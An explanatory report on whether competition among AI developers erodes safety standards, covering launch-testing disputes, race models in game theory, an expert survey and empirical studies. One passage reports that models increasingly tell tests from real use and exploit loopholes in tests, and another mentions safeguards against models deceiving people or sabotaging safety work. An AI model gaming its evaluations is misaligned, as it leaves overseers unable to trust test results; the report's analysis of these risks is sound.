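# How competition can erode AI safety standards, and which signs would reveal it

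## What is a race, and what does it mean for a safety standard to erode?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable models before their rivals do. Each company largely decides for itself how much to test and protect a model before the public can use it. Many researchers worry that competition weakens these precautions, with one company testing less because another might release first, and the other then doing the same. This is usually called a race to the bottom on safety.

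OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the kind of case they have in mind. OpenAI announced the model one day before Google's I/O developer conference, where Google was about to present its own AI products (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, says that OpenAI fitted its safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date and invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed source said. An OpenAI spokesman, cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, admitted that the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners. A family suing OpenAI alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the deadline up to compete with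 Google (Los Angeles Times, 2025), but the timing alone cannot confirm this allegation.

### Competition, races and races to the bottom

Most competition doesn't harm safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while the three were at OpenAI, describes the forces that normally push a company to make safe products: customers pay more for them, accidents ruin reputations, and courts and regulators punish failures. Even a price war, which hurts every company in it, mostly benefits customers.

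A race is a competition in which much of the reward depends on being first, or on not being late. It needs no finishing line, since companies can race indefinitely to stay ahead. A new technology does not always start a race, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that these benefits may outweigh the advantage of going first. If they do in AI, developers have less reason to trade safety for speed.

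In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety effort because others do or might, and all end up worse off. Suppose two developers each plan three months of tests. One cuts its tests to a month and pulls ahead. The other, now likely to come second, cuts its own. They are back where they started relative to each other, except that both are about to release a riskier model. Both would have preferred to keep the three months, but neither wanted to be the only one keeping them. A developer does not even have to see its rival cut anything, because expecting it is enough. (Formal models of AI races work out when this logic holds and when it fails.)

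Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive enough to keep standards at a tolerable level. They expected those forces to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, developers struggle to measure it themselves, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

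Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a developer's good practice pressures rivals to match it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the strategy by pointing out that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. OpenAI has also stopped a launch, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026). Competition was intense in both cases, so a race evidently does not make every decision less safe.

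### What a safety standard consists of

Here, a safety standard means the level of testing, security and safeguards that an organisation applies in practice, whether or not it is written down. For a developer (an organisation that trains AI models), much of this is testing before release whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. Outside testers may then look for what the developer's own staff missed. Security teams guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and blocks abuse. Askell and colleagues add a willingness to delay or abandon a system that fails its tests, without which testing changes nothing.

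These parts can change separately. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share one access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. An observer who checks only whether outside testing took place can easily miss this weakening. Protection inside the companies is even harder to see. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, cites the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

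A standard can also come to provide less protection without changing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that runs the same tests as last year for the same number of weeks has not lowered its standard, but it may know less about its model than it did last year.

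Most people meet AI through adopters, organisations such as banks and news outlets that use models in their own work or products. An adopter's safety standard covers what data the model can reach, who checks its output, and which decisions stay with a person. Adopters can race too, if each fears that a competitor will automate first.

### The written rule and the practice

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and for what to do if it is. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The main kind of rule is the if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to apply a certain safeguard, or pause, if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do.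 A rule may also depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which rivals' models are already available.

Most of these rules began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they still write the framework themselves and may change it.

A company can fall short of its safety standard without changing the written policy. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Gallagher gives this account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such breaches.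 Drew reported the same violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI responded that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

A company can also weaken its written standard without changing its practice. Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause in February 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean its staff did any less testing afterwards. A strict rule can also distort the measurement it depends on. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, anyone who reads only the frameworks, or only the test results, can misjudge whether standards are getting stronger or weaker.

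### When a lower standard is not erosion

Erosion means lowering a safety standard without better knowledge of the risk to justify it. A reduction justified by such knowledge is adaptation, which is often good. NASA quarantined the first crews to return from the Moon in case they carried lunar microbes, and stopped in 1971 after finding no sign of life in the samples. An AI developer might likewise drop an expensive test after showing that a cheaper one catches the same failures.

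Askell and colleagues count a system as responsibly developed only if its risks are tolerable and the evidence behind the risk estimates is good enough. A developer that relaxes a rule on a hunch fails the second condition, even if the hunch turns out to be right.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard it can be to judge whether a safety standard has eroded. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026, and it was the first that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods, which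 it said this model could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

That judgement about risk has some logic, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage by itself. But OpenAI also said that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relies on proxy tests. It explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The narrower reading may be adaptation, but the evidence offered for it is thin, and the company holds most of the information an outsider would need to decide.

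A safety standard erodes, in the sense used here, when a developer drops a safeguard because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model without one. The developer's own release may add little harm, and the decision may even be defensible, but it counts as erosion because nobody has learned that the model is safer than they thought.

### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics". It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then may revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

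For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

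| Risk | Mean severity (of 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity of all the risks. The 95% confidence interval for its estimated chance of catastrophe was 12.0% to 21.6%. It also showed one of the largest drops when experts assumed some effort to reduce it. The experts may think races are comparatively easy to calm, or a high figure may have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study design which explanation is right. One expert wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as forming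 a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police each other, but was less certain about rivalry between countries. Another cited the car and chemical industries and expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that great harm was probable.

These figures need some discounting, because only the 68 experts who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics could rate it, and people who specialise in a danger may be the ones most worried about it. When all 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The description given to the experts was also of competitors rushing out AI systems, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which includes the assumption that racing makes releases less safe. The ratings therefore reflect how bad informed people think the result would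 be, and are not evidence that competition is lowering standards.

### What an observer has to establish

Evidence that competition is eroding safety standards has to show that a race exists, that standards are falling, and that the race is causing the fall. It is easy to assume the third after finding the first two together.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). The timing suggests a race, and if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released its model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without a required safeguard. But this doesn't show that competition caused any omission. OpenAI may have read its rule the same way all along, in which case it might have left the safeguard out even if Anthropic had been six months behind.

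Shorter testing has more than one possible cause too. Axios links the squeeze on outside testers to both the pace of releases and the soaring cost of the computing power that large tests use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says testing windows are short because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Testimony about motive is better evidence of the cause. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3, and that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were unnamed, though, and outsiders cannot check their account.

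Direct proof is rare, so observers have to rely on indicators. An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a race is eroding standards than if it is not, and its likelihood ratio is how many times more likely. Suppose developers shortened their tests in six out of ten periods of real erosion and in three out of ten periods without it. The ratio would be two, which is weak evidence on its own. Leading indicators, such as the time allowed for testing, change before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, change only afterwards.

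A watchlist is a fixed set of indicators that someone checks regularly, with a stated level at which each calls for a response. Fixing the set beforehand matters because a person who picks the signs afterwards can nearly always find some that fit. Even a good watchlist will sometimes lead to a false alarm, when observers report a race that isn't happening, or a missed warning, when a real race or erosion goes unreported. Making the list more sensitive reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms. If every lost week of testing called for a response, observers would catch more real erosion, but they would also raise the alarm whenever a developer had found a faster way to run the same tests.

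## Why would a developer that values safety cut it when a rival is close?

An observer has to work out what a race would make developers do before choosing good indicators. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange because it is puzzling that neither developer slows down when both say they would prefer to.

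Economists and political scientists have studied this puzzle with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own. None of the models closely describes a real company, but they are useful for showing which assumptions lead to a race to the bottom and which prevent one.

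### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

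A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds the rival winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from distrust of what the rival would do with the technology, not only from hatred.

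Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can still win, but only by taking fewer precautions, with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The laggard therefore accepts defeat if

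s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader whose safety exceeds Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, loses to a laggard willing to take the risk. Choosing less safety than that adds unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore conclude that the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Lowering enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5. The laggard could then win with a safety level of about 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to cut further. A lead of 0.4 at the same enmity allows complete safety. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero.

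The leader in this model wants to avoid a disaster as much as anyone. But if it insists on complete safety with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader gets no value from that outcome, even though it is far safer than where the race ends up, so it cuts its own precautions slightly to get back in front. The laggard responds by cutting its own further. They stop only when the laggard has no precautions left to cut and the leader's safety level is down to 0.2.

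### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2:

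| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes all three races more dangerous, but under other settings it can make a race safer. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In that case, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, adding three teams lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

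In the table, disaster is more likely when teams know more, because teams that discover they are close compete harder. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Ignorance is always safest in their model, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

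In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side sometimes win by luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Information about rivals can then raise or lower the risk, since two sides may discover that they are close and drop their precautions, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut them. In their model, public knowledge of each side's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive.

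They expect decisiveness to be low where researchers must search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high where a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Decisiveness would therefore be higher for AI models that improve mainly through more computing power and refinements of known methods than for a field that still depends on unpredictable breakthroughs.

### A desperate laggard

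Armstrong's model suggests that the main danger is a narrowing lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

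In one illustration, deploying a version at the edge of a state's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% for a version one step below. A laggard at the lowest level of knowledge has only the riskier option. It gambles if it minds losing a great deal and its crude version has a decent chance of winning. Once it catches up, it can compete with the same capability at much lower risk. If it minds losing only moderately, or is too weak to win by gambling, it waits until it catches up, and the tie is then more dangerous than the gap.

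In Armstrong's model, the laggard never wins in equilibrium and adds to the risk only by forcing the leader to cut safety. Stafford's laggard can win from behind, so its own recklessness also adds to the risk. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. With enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. An improvement that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would then deploy. Below about 17%, further improvements reduce the danger, since both states would deploy anyway.

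A leader might also be able to trade for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it.

### When caution survives

In 2019, Askell and colleagues set out a simpler test for whether caution can last. A developer should stay cautious if that has a higher expected value than cutting corners, given how likely it thinks its rival is to stay cautious. Suppose each of two developers gets 10 if both are cautious and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 8 and the cautious one gets 2. A developer should then be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be cautious too.

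If liability reduced the gain from being the only developer to cut safety from 8 to 4, the necessary trust would fall to 25%. But if that gain were 12, no amount of trust would be enough, because a developer would do better by cutting safety no matter what its rival did. Askell and colleagues identify five things that encourage caution: more trust, a larger shared gain from caution, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cuts safety alone, and a worse result if everyone cuts it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar switch. As reckless developers in its model bear more of the risk themselves, caution becomes a possible stable outcome and eventually the only one.

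Treating the decision to cut safety as a one-time choice makes cooperation look harder than it usually is, because developers that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cheats. But they may disagree about whether someone has cheated, since safety comes in degrees and promises are often vague.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms over time in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too.

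If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point at which stopping would be the best choice even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and follow. But if each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen even with faster detection if each firm has too little confidence that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

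This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond. A test score showing that two developers are level could speed up a race, while proof that a rival has paused would slow it down.

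In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

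*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about high risk, namely that players race however large the catastrophe would be. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a player who waits still suffers from the leader's disaster, so waiting protects nobody. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly assumes that countries value their capability relative to their opponent's, and safety falls to the minimum workable level. Whether a large shared danger stops a race therefore depends on whether a player that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

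### Whether rivals follow a developer that slows down

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there.

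To see how this can be rational, suppose three firms are equally likely to win a race. Whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to every firm, and a 40% chance of a safe success, which is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others. Winning is therefore worth −0.2 on average. A firm that drops out while the others continue with the same risk has an expected loss of 0.6. If it stays in, its one-in-three chance of winning reduces that loss to about 0.47. The firms all stay in because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," even though all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

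A firm in this position may sincerely want regulation while spending billions on development, so its public warnings are poor evidence about whether it is racing.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so limiting access to computing power, a popular remedy, could backfire. A cautious public project, however, could lead private firms to be more careful.

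Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to go more slowly itself. Gan (2026) is less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When one company in Gan's model adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and under some prize structures they may not slow at all. In the same model, a rule that binds every company achieves much more.

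Gan estimates how much racing adds to the risk in a scenario where AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while letting them keep racing, would reduce it only to 53.6%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that it doesn't slow the race in the model because it provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

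The companies in this model rush because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan attributes most of the speed to the prize. At the racing pace, delaying another month would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the danger to others that a company ignores would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the prize has to account for the rest.

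That result depends heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at an assumed pace. The prize in the calculation therefore partly stands for whatever the other explanations don't account for. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace. The difference between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact number of months.

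### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else to try

Competition can also make developers wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing now wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the product is safe. An unsafe product can cause great harm, but the firm pays for only part of it. The paper compares the firms' choices with those that would maximize their combined profit.

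If private testing works well, the firms would both be better off testing before release. They may release early anyway, because each wants the advantage of being first. This is more likely when their technologies are similar. A head start only matters if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and when the technologies are similar, if one product is safe, the other probably is too. In some cases, both firms waiting and both firms rushing are equilibria, and the firms rush because each fears missing out.

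If private testing works badly, a firm can learn whether its technology is safe by watching a similar rival release first. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to take the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both released. For a given first-mover advantage, the typical result shifts from premature release to too little entry as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the danger is high enough, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

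So a postponed launch isn't always a sign of high standards, since the developer may just be waiting to learn from a rival's accident. The argument for earlier entry also depends on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. It is weak when anyone can download the model's weights, or when a catastrophe can't be reversed.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a firm without competitors should bear. The share of the harm it pays for should equal its profit as a share of the combined gains to the firm and its customers. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. Full liability would make it delay products that are worth having. Competing firms may still release too early under this rule, unless being first also becomes less of an advantage or their technologies become less similar.

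### The case that buyers and courts reward safety

Most of the race models assume that safety makes a developer less likely to win. The economics of product safety usually assumes the opposite. Askell and colleagues note that, in the ideal case of full information and well-functioning markets, companies should invest as much in safety as is best for society. Competition then helps, because a careless company loses customers to a careful one.

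*To regulate or not* (2019) models a simple version of this choice. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and a careless developer earns nothing from its product if others discover its carelessness. If a careless developer works twice as fast as its only rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. If we ignore what it saves on precautions and any prize for finishing first, cutting corners no longer pays once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%.

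There is a good argument that this covers much of what can go wrong with AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is hard to separate from quality improvements, so fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. For example, a business will pay more for a coding assistant that doesn't delete its files.

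The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, since most of the victims would not be customers. Courts can't make a company pay more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage adds nothing to what it pays. Courts also impose liability only after the harm has happened. If a sudden advance let a developer pull far ahead, it could collect its reward before customers or courts had reacted.

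The answer depends on whether we assume that precautions make a developer more or less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues leave buyers out of their model, but adding them is easy. Suppose buyers' preference for safer products makes up for a fraction v of the ground that precautions lose. The laggard then has to cut its safety further to overtake, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(e(1 − v)), again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 if buyers make up for half the loss. If they make up for 80% of it, the leader's safety is complete.

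The fraction will differ between precautions at the same company. It should be high for preventing errors that annoy paying customers, and close to zero for guarding a model's weights or testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because customers see little of that work. A developer could therefore make its product more reliable while weakening its protection against catastrophe.

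### What the models predict an observer would see

The models broadly agree that a bigger reward for beating rivals makes developers less careful, if nothing else changes. Together with the economics of product safety, this suggests that cuts should appear first in precautions that buyers can't see. An indicator based on customer complaints would miss them. The models disagree more about how developers respond to particular events:

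| Event | Prediction of less caution | Prediction of more caution |
|---|---|---|
| A laggard catches up | The leader cuts its precautions (Armstrong and colleagues) | A capable laggard that badly wants to win stops gambling (Stafford and colleagues) |
| More developers join | Each puts more of its resources into speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | The winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks, if teams know only their own strength and skill matters most (Armstrong and colleagues) |
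| Developers learn how strong their rivals are | They find that they are close and compete harder (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | They find that they are far apart and relax (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
| One developer slows down | Rivals continue if they consider the risk low (Fudenberg and Koh) | Rivals slow down if the commitment is credible (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues), though perhaps only partly (Gan) |
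| A rival releases a similar product | Others rush to avoid missing out (Choi and colleagues) | Others wait to see whether it is safe (Choi and colleagues) |

Because of these disagreements, a watchlist shouldn't always treat a narrowing gap as a warning sign. An observer would need to record each developer's position in the race as well as its precautions. If leaders shorten their safety tests as rivals approach, Armstrong's account fits better. If developers that are somewhat behind run the shortest tests, then lengthen them after catching up, the observer should worry more about the laggards than the leaders.

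## Does competition lower standards when it is measured?

Game theory can show how competition might make developers less careful, but not how often it does. This is difficult to measure because companies with many rivals also differ from others in their size, customers and technology, so a good study needs a comparison that separates the effect of competition from the effects of those differences. Direct evidence about AI developers is scarce, and most of what we know comes from a game played for small sums of money and from other fields, including car inspections and biology.

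### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play a simple AI race. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and earned more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the two players split if they tied.

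A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves the player had made, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Even at 90%, the temptation to play unsafe was strong. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and your rival always plays safe. If you do too, you tie and get half the prize. A single unsafe move wins you the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, but your rival can work this out too.

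Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 players they analysed, those in the 60% group chose unsafe moves 55.8% of the time after the first round, compared with 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had behaved, and its players chose unsafe moves 64.0% of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% was therefore associated with a drop of only about eight percentage points in unsafe moves.

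The clearest of the other patterns in the data was that players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.863. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. The odds of an unsafe move, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a safe one, were therefore about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

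The size of this effect depends on the analysis. When Fernández Domingos and Han let it vary with the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds ratio fell to 1.9 for a player who had just played safe. In their preregistered regression, which also allowed each pair to have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

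The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 34% in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048). The other, which left out what the player did in the first round, gave a smaller effect that could easily be chance (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often, possibly because playing unsafe was how they got ahead.

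Exploratory results like these help researchers choose what to test next, but they are weak evidence because anyone who searches a dataset for patterns will find some by chance. The experiment also didn't randomize the rivals' moves, so a player's unsafe move may have been a response to something several rounds earlier. The biggest limitation is that every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show whether competition itself made anyone less careful.

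### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each shape first. Hill and Stein (2025) chose this field for *Race to the Bottom* because the Protein Data Bank, a public database, has objective quality scores for each structure. One score is the resolution of the experimental data, which researchers can't improve by writing a more impressive paper.

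Hill and Stein couldn't see how much competition each team expected, so they used facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They compared promising proteins (at the 90th percentile of this measure) with unpromising ones (at the 10th). About 6% of the unpromising projects ended up in a race between teams, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher for the promising ones. A typical unpromising project took 1.8 years, and teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner. The promising projects were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the bottom quarter.

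The result barely changed after adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules, which might have made important proteins harder to study. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein also looked at human proteins, which attract more competition than those of other organisms. Their structures were slightly less complex on average but still lower in quality.

The most convincing comparison is with structural genomics groups, government-funded researchers whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins. They cared less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. Their drop in quality was smaller than other researchers', but it should have been the same if promising proteins were just harder. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed.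 Researchers from several fields worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed the competition was intense.

The evidence that competition lowers quality is stronger than the evidence that it saves time. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in time was no longer statistically clear.

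Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams in this field who were beaten to publication got 21% fewer citations, which is far from a total loss. Researchers evidently start cutting corners even when the prize isn't winner-take-all.

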